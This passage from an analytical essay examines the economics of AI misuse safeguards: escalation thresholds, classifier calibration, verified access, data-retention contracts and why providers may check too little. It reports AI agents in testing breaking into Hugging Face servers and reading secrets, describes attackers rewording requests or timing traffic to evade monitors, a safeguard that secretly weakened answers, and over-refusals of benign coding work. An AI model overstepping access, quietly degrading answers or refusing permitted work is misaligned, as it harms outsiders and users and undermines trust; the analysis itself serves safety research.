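Switching models was meant to be gentler than refusing, but doing it without users' knowledge angered many of them. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later, in September, users of GPT-4o, an older model, noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on "sensitive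 and emotional topics". ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described this routing as a safeguard for "acute distress". The wider trigger catches far more harmless conversations, such as those of people who are grieving but in no danger. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". Turley's statement gave no figures for how many messages the system rerouted or how many of those needed it.

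The next dispute involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 with classifiers for suspicious cyber activity. The company warned that developers doing security work might be affected while it calibrated the classifiers. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user reported that the model had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, which happened again after they had verified their identity. The log showed the switch but not the reason for it, which the user suspected was the cyber checks.

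OpenAI rerouted some users because of those checks. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted a help article in which the company said it planned to notify rerouted users and told them how to verify their identity to regain access. The participant accused OpenAI of "locking people out" over false triggers. Posts like these show how a false alarm feels, but annoyed users are more likely to post, so the posts can't show how often false alarms happen or how many customers leave.

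Anthropic's users had similar problems. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused on the grounds of "violative cyber content". Because the refusal was visible, Helton at least knew to try something else.

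Fable 5 launched in June with a safeguard that would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash after readers found this in the model's 319-page system card. An engineer could spend days following deliberately poor advice without knowing why it failed. Hidden weakening also affects users who are never flagged, because they can't tell whether a bad answer was weakened or is the model's best.

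Anthropic apologized within days and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. In the apology, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that invisible safeguards had let it aim narrowly and ship quickly "with very few false positives". Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust. A provider that tells users when they are flagged may therefore have to flag more users, at least at first. Telling them also lets harmless users report mistakes, and the provider needs those reports to find out whether false positives really are rare.

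Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that when Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, the company said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allows users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, so the classifier did not necessarily become 60% more accurate.

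### Verified access

A provider can also reduce false alarms by learning who is asking. A request to find weaknesses in a bank's server may come from the bank's security team or from a thief, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the text alone. In the earlier illustration, 16 of the 50 blocked exchanges were harmful, or about one in three. If a vetted group attempted harm a tenth as often and the safeguards worked the same way, only about one blocked exchange in 22 would be harmful. Each block would prevent less harm on average and cost just as much, so it makes sense to loosen the safeguards for that group.

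By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program reduces classifier-based refusals for approved defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the second adds authorized penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development, and the highest covers critical infrastructure and the most severe techniques.

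These programs favor people who belong to certain institutions. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters who apply to Anthropic as individuals can get only the lowest tier, even if they do the same work as a company's penetration testers. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. OpenAI limits its life-science program to select institutions that have service agreements with it. Institutions may be easier to verify and hold responsible, which is a reason to treat them differently, but the people excluded from these programs still get false alarms.

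Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behavior. A provider that relaxes its checks on a vetted customer's requests therefore has more reason to watch how the account is used.

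### Contracts that limit monitoring

Some business customers want less of that monitoring. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider does not keep prompts and replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms may need such a contract to meet their confidentiality duties. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction alone, so they can miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests.

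Anthropic initially refused to offer zero data retention for Fable 5. From the model's launch on June 9, 2026, businesses had to let Anthropic keep their data for at least 30 days. The change affected only organizations that had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across stored interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's rule.

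Less than three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement for eligible customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pushback from enterprises. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, sends alerts to the customer's staff, and doesn't require human review at Anthropic. More than 100 customers helped develop it, and Anthropic says it talked with every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

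There is a good case for letting customers review their own alerts. A bank's security team knows which employees are supposed to be testing its systems, so it can clear a false alarm that would puzzle an outsider. It may also be allowed to read documents that Anthropic's staff are not. But the customer is then reviewing its own conduct, and if a senior employee or the company itself is responsible for the misuse, the people who receive the alert may have reasons to ignore it.

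The transition is better evidence of bargaining power than the final design. Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Yet it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 before the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers, the less expensive safeguard, still apply to all these customers' traffic, so they avoided only the search for patterns over time. People on consumer plans had no similar choice. Anthropic may have judged the added risk to be small because it selected these customers and limited the offer to their internal business applications.

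API customers whose privacy contracts guarantee zero retention are exposed to more interruptions from false alarms, because OpenAI blocks individual requests from them in addition to the account-level restrictions it applies to everyone. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

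## Choosing which requests get the expensive check

If a provider can assign a monetary cost to compute, false alarms and misses, it can calculate how high the probability that an exchange is harmful must be to justify running the expensive check.

### The threshold formula

The calculation needs five quantities:

- c, the cost of one expensive check (c2 in the earlier compute formula)
- a, the share of harmless exchanges that the check wrongly blocks
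- k, the cost of one such false alarm
- d, the share of harmful exchanges that the check catches
- L, the loss from a miss, including losses to people outside the company

Suppose an exchange has probability p of being harmful. If the provider skips the check, the expected loss is p × L. If it runs the check, it pays c, still loses L when the exchange is harmful and the check misses it, and pays k when the exchange is harmless and the check blocks it. The expected cost of checking is therefore

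c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × a × k

This is less than p × L whenever p is above

p* = (c + a·k) / (d·L + a·k)

The numerator is the expected cost of escalating a harmless exchange. When L, the loss from a miss, is large, the threshold p* is roughly that cost divided by d × L, so doubling L roughly halves p*.

The idea of escalating only some requests goes back to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should pass a decision on instead of making it. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes from that work that the escalation threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so the same detector should escalate more requests when the stakes rise.

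If compute is free (c = 0) and everything above the threshold counts as flagged (a = d = 1), the formula simplifies to k / (L + k). *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this version for alerts in a security operations center. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so analysts should look at any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being real.

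### A worked example

Misuse of a public AI service is much rarer than that. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The expensive check costs 0.2 cents per exchange. It catches every harmful exchange it is run on and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, and each wrongful block costs $1. The 1% of exchanges that the cheap screen scores as riskiest contain 80 of the harmful ones, the riskiest 5.5% contain 95, and the riskiest 10% contain 98. The 5.5% matches the escalation rate in Anthropic's production test, but the other numbers are invented.

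| Escalation rate | Checks per day | Harmful exchanges caught | Compute per extra catch | Compute and false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 80 | $2.50 | $9 |
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 95 | $60 | $210 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 98 | $300 | $1,050 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 100 | $9,000 | $31,500 |

Raising the share of requests checked from 1% to 5.5% adds 450,000 checks. They cost $900 and catch 15 more harmful exchanges, or $60 per extra catch. Raising the share to 10% costs another $900 and catches only three more, at $300 each. Each step also causes about 2,250 false alarms. Including their cost, an extra catch costs $210 in the first step and $1,050 in the second.

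Average costs can hide this. If a miss costs $500, the provider should stop at an escalation rate of 5.5% rather than 10%, because the increase catches only three more harmful exchanges a day, at $1,050 each. The average cost at 10% is still only about $71 per catch, since the provider spends $7,000 a day to catch 98 harmful exchanges.

If a miss costs $5,000, p* is about 1 in 714,000. The average exchange has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, so the provider should check even exchanges that look several times safer than average. When a miss is expensive and a check is cheap, most of the exchanges worth checking do not look suspicious.

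Escalating a harmless exchange costs 0.7 cents here, of which false alarms account for 0.5 cents. Making compute free would therefore lower the threshold by less than a third, while halving the check's false-alarm rate would lower it by slightly more than a third.

Similar arithmetic gives an upper threshold, above which the provider should block an exchange without checking it. If the check is perfect, that threshold is a 99.8% probability of harm. But if the check misses 5% of harmful exchanges and each miss costs $5,000, blocking becomes cheaper than checking at a probability of about 0.4%, because the check might wrongly clear the exchange. This assumes that the check's verdict is final, whereas in Anthropic's system the probe's score still counts afterwards.

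### When capacity runs out

The formula assumes that the provider can buy as many checks as it wants at price c. In practice, it may have a fixed number of accelerators for safeguards, and must then set the threshold high enough that they can handle all the escalated exchanges.

Suppose a miss costs $5,000 but there is capacity for only 550,000 checks a day. The provider escalates the riskiest 5.5% of exchanges, and an exchange at the cutoff might have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful. Checking it prevents an expected loss of 10 cents and adds half a cent in expected false-alarm costs, so the check is worth 9.5 cents, although its compute costs only 0.2 cents. With this fixed budget, the provider checks the same exchanges it would if c were 9.5 cents, which is also the most it should pay for one more check.

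The extra 9.3 cents comes from a Lagrange multiplier, which is the value of relaxing a constraint by one unit. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives the condition for the best thresholds in a chain of models where each passes difficult questions to a more expensive one. At those thresholds, the last dollar spent on escalation yields the same expected gain in accuracy at every step. By the same logic, a provider with separate screens for biology and hacking should move compute between them until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same expected loss.

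Kramár and colleagues use a similar procedure to find the best settings for Google's probe. They start by sending every prompt to the language model, then remove prompts in the order that adds the least error per call avoided. If the budget falls between two settings, the system can use each for a random share of traffic.

Bouchard's experiments also suggest a correction to the formula. They used eight models on five benchmarks of ordinary questions, with no safety tasks. Allowing more than two models in the chain did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. One reason is that questions that are hard for the cheap model are often hard for the expensive one too. If the same is true of safeguards, the check's detection rate will be lower on borderline exchanges than on average, and the provider should set d to the borderline rate.

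Capacity and traffic also change during the day. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for human review of social media posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds to decide which posts go to reviewers, so the queue overflows at some times and reviewers have too little to do at others. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier exceeds the loss from delaying other posts, which they estimate from the length of the queue. In their simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

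An AI provider would therefore set a higher threshold when traffic is heavy and a lower one at night. Attackers could exploit this by waiting for the busiest hour, or by flooding the provider with harmless requests that look slightly risky. Expected losses per miss might then rise just when the provider is checking the smallest share of requests.

A provider could instead use less compute for each check when capacity is short. The monitor in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary activation probe that can add terms for combinations of activations, which improve its accuracy but take more compute. An operator can choose how many terms to use for all traffic, or have the monitor add terms only while its score is ambiguous. All the terms are computed from the served model's activations, though, so they are likely to share more blind spots than a probe and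 a separate classifier do.

### Targets that stand in for the formula

Developers tend to set published safeguards to a tolerable rate of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and set the earlier first screen to catch most known attacks. Monitoring research also tends to focus on false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, concentrates on the probability of flagging safe text and leaves missed detections to an appendix.

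Such targets are practical because a provider can measure refusals of ordinary conversations without knowing how many attacks it faces or what a miss costs. But any choice of threshold still implies a cost per miss. In the worked example, a provider that escalates 5.5% of traffic but declines to escalate 10% is acting as if a miss costs between $210 and $1,050.

If attacks become ten times as common and the cheap screen ranks them equally well, each extra catch costs a tenth as much. Keeping the escalation rate at 5.5% then implies a loss per miss of only $21 to $105. If attacks become a tenth as common, the implied loss rises to between $2,100 and $10,500. The provider's own estimate of the loss per miss has not changed, so it should escalate more requests when attacks become more common and fewer when they become rarer.

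A refusal target implies a loss per miss in the same way. With 10 million harmless exchanges a day, raising the target from 0.1% to 0.2% would cause 10,000 more false alarms a day, costing $10,000 in the example. If that stopped one more harmful exchange a day, a provider that kept the lower target would be valuing a miss at less than $10,000. If it stopped ten more, the provider would be valuing a miss at less than $1,000. Calculating the real figure for Anthropic would require knowing how many more attacks a higher target would stop on live traffic.

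If the provider instead sets the first screen to catch most known attacks, it has to escalate as much traffic as that target requires, so a worse screen makes each catch more expensive. Anthropic's small language model escalated about 10% of traffic under this rule. In the worked example, raising the escalated share from 5.5% to 10% is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than $1,050.

Google's published weights allow a more direct calculation. Kramár and colleagues chose their probe's threshold to minimize a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms among ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. One miss still counts for more than one false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms, or $10,000 if a false alarm costs $1. If one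 in 1,000 is an attack, the figure is only $100.

When they compared whole systems, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally, so security professionals get more of the false alarms.

### Pricing a catastrophe

L is the most uncertain number in the formula. Suppose a missed exchange could contribute to a $100 billion disaster. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. At one in a million, L is $100,000, and the provider in the worked example should check everything. At one in a billion, L is $100, and the provider should escalate only 1%.

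The loss from missing a request also depends on whether the safeguards catch the user's other requests, which using a single L for every exchange leaves out. If someone needs help many times, missing one request matters less when the provider is likely to catch the next one and ban the user.

*Removable Defects* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about high stakes. In its model, the running cost of a detector grows only with the logarithm of one over the miss rate, so each tenfold cut in misses adds the same amount. However, the number of labeled examples of fatal errors needed to certify a near-zero miss rate grows in proportion to L. For a disaster that has never happened, a developer would have to use simulated examples.

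Even so, the formula can be used in reverse to find what a provider's policy implies about L, the cost of a miss. Given the costs in the example, a provider that escalates 10% of traffic and won't check the rest is acting as if a miss costs less than $31,500. Its biosecurity staff may not know the true figure, but they can say whether that limit is plausible. If every reasonable estimate of L is above $31,500, the provider should check everything and doesn't need a more precise estimate.

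### Scores are not probabilities

The formula compares p* with the probability that an exchange is harmful, but classifiers produce scores, which may not be accurate probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, 1% of the exchanges with a score of 0.01 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested how well several safety classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy. Even the best-matched classifier had an average gap of about 9 percentage points, and some of the classifiers that best ranked harmful text above harmless text had less reliable confidence scores. A provider using a threshold of 1 in 100,000 needs far greater precision.

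Some classifiers give almost no intermediate scores, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before judging images and text, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When its false-alarm rate was capped at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A cheap screen can also be confidently wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained word- and character-frequency classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. The system escalated a prompt to a second classifier only if the first score was between 0.35 and 0.65. The screen scored 72.2% of the unfamiliar attacks below 0.35, so they were never escalated. When the second classifier was run on all the unfamiliar attacks, it detected 97.5% of them.

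Majhi and colleagues also tried a narrower range, from 0.45 to 0.55. The width made almost no difference on familiar attacks, but on unfamiliar ones the wider range raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.478 to 0.573. A provider that tuned the range on familiar attacks would have had no reason to pay for the wider one.

The range is poorly suited to rare, serious harm. If the scores were true probabilities, skipping the check on a prompt with a 35% chance of being harmful would make sense only if a miss cost less than two cents, given the other costs in the worked example. Escalating the most uncertain cases is reasonable when misses and false alarms cost about the same. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that earlier safety systems of this kind rarely corrected for miscalibrated scores or unequal costs.

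A provider can avoid part of this problem because it needs the scores only to rank exchanges. It can lower the threshold a little, count how many more harmful exchanges it catches, and stop when each extra catch costs more than L. But that count is hard to get. In the worked example, going from 5.5% to 10% makes the expensive check flag about 2,253 more exchanges a day, of which three are harmful. Someone would have to review all of them to find the three, and repeat this for weeks to get a stable average.

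### Traffic the threshold was not set on

Even a well-chosen threshold can go wrong when the traffic changes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, then left it alone:

| Test data | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items caught |
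|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions similar to the validation set | 5.44% of sessions | 93.1% of passages |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% of sessions | None in the data |
| Single requests about cybersecurity | 5.73% of requests | 78.7% of requests |

The probe flagged about 0.5% of ordinary coding sessions, a tenth of the 5% target. A provider that wanted to escalate 5% of such traffic would leave most of its capacity for the expensive check unused at this threshold. The drop in recall on single requests is more worrying, because a provider can't detect it in its own traffic without knowing which requests were harmful.

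Cunningham and colleagues set the older classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the classifiers refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's production traffic. In Google's tests, a simple probe using the same threshold throughout missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined how changes in the kind of request affect safety routing, where a program reads each request and chooses which of several models will answer it. Routing differs from escalating exchanges to a check, but both depend on predicting harm from limited information. Their main data were published results for 44 models on 393 requests from HELM Safety, a benchmark of harmful requests. They split the requests into training and test sets in two ways, at random and by keeping whole categories of harm out of training.

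The router had to predict whether a given model would answer a request harmfully. When the data was split randomly into training and test sets, it had an 86% chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one. When it was tested on categories that weren't in its training data, the chance was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bhatti and Vaddina were mainly concerned with what evaluators compare a router to. The usual baseline is the best single model, but some evaluators pick that model using the test results, which nobody has when deploying a system. With all 44 models available and new categories of harm in the test set, the model chosen from the test results gave no harmful answers. The model that looked best in training gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests, and the router to 8.2%. The router therefore did worse than the first model and about 3 points better than the second,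 but that gain came from choosing a better single model for all requests, so it is not evidence that routing request by request works on unfamiliar harms.

Hindsight made the baseline look better by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with random splits and by 4.5 to 11.3 points with new categories, depending on the number of models. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with all 44 models, it falls from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only one of the two automated judges decides what counts as harmful. Only three of the seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance.

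Testing an escalation threshold requires the same care. A random sample of old attacks will mostly contain types that the screen has already seen, so recall on that sample will overstate recall on new types. A provider should use older attacks to choose its threshold and any simpler system it wants to compare, then test both on new types. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for averaging their probe and classifier using the same attacks on which they reported results. They found that equal weights were nearly as good, so reusing the attacks probably inflated those results only slightly, but this is little evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar attacks.

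### Users who learn the threshold

The attackers in the example so far have not reacted to the safeguards, but real attackers can reword a request until it scores below the threshold. Pauses or switches to another model help them tell when they have succeeded. Tests on recorded attacks don't measure this adaptation. When Alfano and colleagues replayed jailbreaks that had worked on their model, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had found those jailbreaks without feedback from the probe.

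Hospitals have a similar problem when they look for employees who snoop in patient records. They can inspect only a few suspicious accesses, and employees can learn which ones get inspected. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models this as a game in which the auditor chooses how to prioritize alerts and potential violators decide how to respond, including whether to give up. If the auditor never inspects some kind of access, violators will choose that kind.

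A simple inspection game shows why random checks help. Suppose the provider runs the expensive check on a random share q of the exchanges below the threshold. An attacker gains g if a harmful exchange gets through and loses F if caught, for example because the provider bans an account that was hard to get. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − q·d) × g − q·d × F

An attacker no longer expects to gain from an attack when q is at least g / (d × (g + F)). The payoff in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) has the same form, with a punishment that applies only if the auditor inspects the target.

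If a successful exchange is worth $100 to the attacker, getting caught costs them $9,900 and the check never misses, then checking 1% at random is enough to make attacks not worth making. In the worked example, this would add 94,500 checks a day, at a cost of about $660 including false alarms. If attackers didn't react, the added checks would catch one more harmful exchange every 20 days, at a cost of about $13,000 per catch. The threshold formula would reject these checks if a miss cost $5,000. But if all 100 attackers learned to stay below the threshold, the provider would catch none of them without random checks, which would remove the incentive to attack.

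The result depends heavily on F. If getting caught costs the attacker only $100, the provider would have to check half of the exchanges below the threshold. If a banned user can open a new account for free, random checks don't deter misuse unless they cover every exchange. Random checks work better against projects that take many requests. With 1% random checking, someone who sends 300 harmful requests from one account has about a 5% chance of never being checked. Identity verification also strengthens deterrence, because it makes a banned account harder to replace.

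Random checks also let the provider estimate what its cheap screen misses, but their deterrent effect depends on attackers believing that the checks will continue. If attacks stopped completely, the checks would find nothing, and the provider could save money by dropping them, which would make attacks worthwhile again. When neither side can commit to a strategy, the game reaches equilibrium when the share of harmful exchanges below the threshold equals p*, the point at which checking just pays for itself. If a miss costs $5,000, that share amounts to about 13 harmful exchanges a day in the worked example.

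*Audit Games* (2013) assumes instead that the defender commits to an inspection rate and the adversary responds to it, which leaves the defender better off. A provider that commits to checking slightly more than 1% of requests at random could deter nearly all of these attackers. To honor that commitment, it has to keep paying for checks that find almost nothing.

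## Why a provider may check too little

The loss L in the threshold formula includes losses to people outside the company. A provider that counts only its own losses uses a smaller L, so it sets a higher threshold and escalates less. In the worked example, suppose a miss does $5,000 of harm in total but costs the provider only $500. The provider will stop at an escalation rate of 5.5%, because going to 10% would cost it $1,050 for each extra harmful exchange it caught, more than the $500 it would save. Society would still gain from the increase, because each extra catch would prevent $5,000 of harm. The table shows the daily value of moving to 10%.

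| | Provider | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | −$900 | 0 | −$900 |
| Extra false alarms | −$2,250 | 0 | −$2,250 |
| Harm prevented | +$1,500 | +$13,500 | +$15,000 |
| Net gain | −$1,650 | +$13,500 | +$11,850 |

Staying at 5.5% saves the provider $1,650 a day and costs other people $13,500. The provider would choose 10% if it bore at least $1,050 (21%) of each $5,000 loss. That share is so low only because the example offers four escalation rates. A provider that could finely adjust its threshold would check slightly too little whenever it bore less than the full loss.

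### What counts as under-flagging

Under-flagging means escalating less traffic than the provider would if it bore all the harm from misses. In this comparison, only the provider's loss per miss changes, while the classifiers, the price of compute and the loss per false alarm stay the same. A provider can under-flag without bad faith, for instance if its managers have never thought about harm to outsiders, and it can do so even if it publishes its escalation rate.

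In the example, five harmful exchanges get through each day at an escalation rate of 5.5%, three of them because the provider under-flags. The other two would also get through at a rate of 10%, and catching them would cost $31,500 each, so they are ordinary classifier errors. An investigator who finds one harmful exchange that got through therefore can't tell whether the provider under-flags without knowing how much catching that exchange would have cost.

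A provider can also break its own stated standard. If it promises to escalate every exchange that scores above 0.2 and an engineer quietly raises the threshold to 0.4, the provider has broken its promise, even if 0.2 was stricter than necessary. But a provider can keep all its promises and still flag too few exchanges, because it decides what to promise and may promise too little.

Sometimes the safeguards flag an exchange and nobody acts. The provider then needs more reviewers, clearer rules or managers willing to follow them, and a lower escalation threshold wouldn't help. The economic cause may be the same as for checking too little, though, since acting on a flag also costs the provider money and often protects someone else.

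If no screen covers part of the traffic, the escalation rate for that part is zero. This is under-flagging if the provider would have screened that part had it borne all the harm itself. If the provider would have left it unscreened even then, because it thought the traffic was safe, the provider misjudged the risk.

The argument that providers under-flag has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company.
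2. The provider sees compute bills and refusals at once, but it seldom sees misses.
3. Rivals and customers punish high costs and refusals.
4. Liability and reputation do not close the gap.

The argument needs both premises 1 and 4. If courts made the provider pay for all the harm, it would not matter who suffered it first. Hidden misses and competition can widen the gap between how much the provider checks and how much it should check.

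### Harm to outsiders

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026 ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face took no part in the tests and had no say in how closely OpenAI monitored them.

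A former OpenAI employee warned of this kind of harm in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. The former employee thinks an AI company is like a biology lab working with new pathogens, where a mistake inside the building can harm people outside it. A carmaker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere.

Providers do bear some of the harm. The same agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI then delayed much of its research while it tightened security. Paying customers also bear some of the harm, but they can respond. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer can demand a refund or move to a competitor, so the provider has a reason to prevent such deletions.

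The gap therefore depends on the type of harm. It is smallest when a model's mistake hurts the paying customer, and largest when a customer uses the model against a stranger. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam has no subscription to cancel and may never learn which company's model wrote the message. A provider that considered only its own losses would spend more on preventing agent accidents than on preventing equally damaging scams.

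### Misses that nobody sees

The day after moving from 5.5% to 10%, the provider in the example would see $900 of extra compute on its bill and hear complaints from some of the 2,250 additional users it had wrongly blocked. The three extra catches would look just like those false alarms until someone reviewed them. If it had stayed at 5.5%, it would have no record of what it had missed.

A provider can take days to notice even a large miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of an intrusion to July 11, when agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20. Those agents were working on OpenAI's own computers, whereas the harm from customer misuse usually happens where the provider can't see it.

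Providers don't necessarily underestimate misses. Companies that have never had a fire still buy fire insurance, and a provider that knows its misses are hidden can look for them, for example by running the expensive check on a random sample of exchanges. But personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn the odds by experience tend to give rare events too little weight, while people who read a description of the same odds tend to give them too much. If a miss turns into a public scandal on one day in 1,000, a manager who holds the job for two years has about an even chance of never seeing one.

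The bias may reverse after a scandal, because one widely publicized miss can then influence a company's decisions more than thousands of refusals that got no publicity. Hidden misses therefore explain lax thresholds better before a scandal than after one.

### Competitors and customers

Price competition is unlikely to matter much for ordinary chat. The $3,150 daily cost of moving to 10% is about 0.03 cents per exchange when spread over 10 million exchanges. Monitoring agents is much more expensive. It takes around a fifth of the compute the agents use, according to OpenAI's internal estimate, so a rival that skipped it could charge noticeably less or serve more customers with the same chips.

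Refusals probably matter more. If a false alarm drives away a customer worth $200 in profit, the provider counts the full $200 as a cost of checking, even though a rival may gain most of it. Competition can therefore make checking cost a provider more than it costs society.

In a post about updating its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that "shift incentives" to help safety keep pace with capabilities. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports OpenAI's argument that a lab holding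 back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

These statements show that OpenAI takes competitive pressure seriously, or that it wants governments to think it does. They concern requirements for whole systems and the pace of development, so they are only indirect evidence about escalation thresholds.

OpenAI has also accepted some large costs that its competitors did not. It slowed its research in August 2026, just after Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web. A month later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Withholding a finished model can cost far more than running extra checks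 on one. OpenAI announced the delay a day before President Trump was due to meet AI executives, whose companies were under pressure over misuse, so concern for its public image could also have contributed to the decision.

Business buyers push for more checking in some cases and less in others. A bank that lets an agent handle its records has good reason to pay for close monitoring of that agent. It has much less reason to pay for checks that stop other customers from writing scams, and it may object to monitoring of its own staff. Anthropic's reversal on data retention came after business buyers pushed against monitoring.

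Cheaper safeguards should weaken the commercial case for checking less, and Anthropic's became about 40 times cheaper over four versions. But in the worked example, the provider would not raise the share it checks from 5.5% to 10% even if compute were free. The extra false alarms alone would cost it $750 per extra catch, more than the $500 it loses from a miss. If the expensive check also made half as many false alarms, that cost would fall to $375 and the provider would choose 10%. Better accuracy can therefore do more than cheaper compute to align a provider's interests with everyone else's.

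### How far liability closes the gap

Economists who study accidents see liability as a way to make people take account of the harm they do to others. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence, under which people must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The threshold formula applies much the same test to each exchange.

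If the provider in the example had to pay $5,000 for every miss, it would move to 10% without being told to. But a victim has to discover that a model was involved and prove a case against its developer. If victims manage this one time in ten, a $5,000 loss costs the provider $500 on average, and at $500 per miss it stops at 5.5%. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts can correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. Damages here would then be $50,000 in each successful case.

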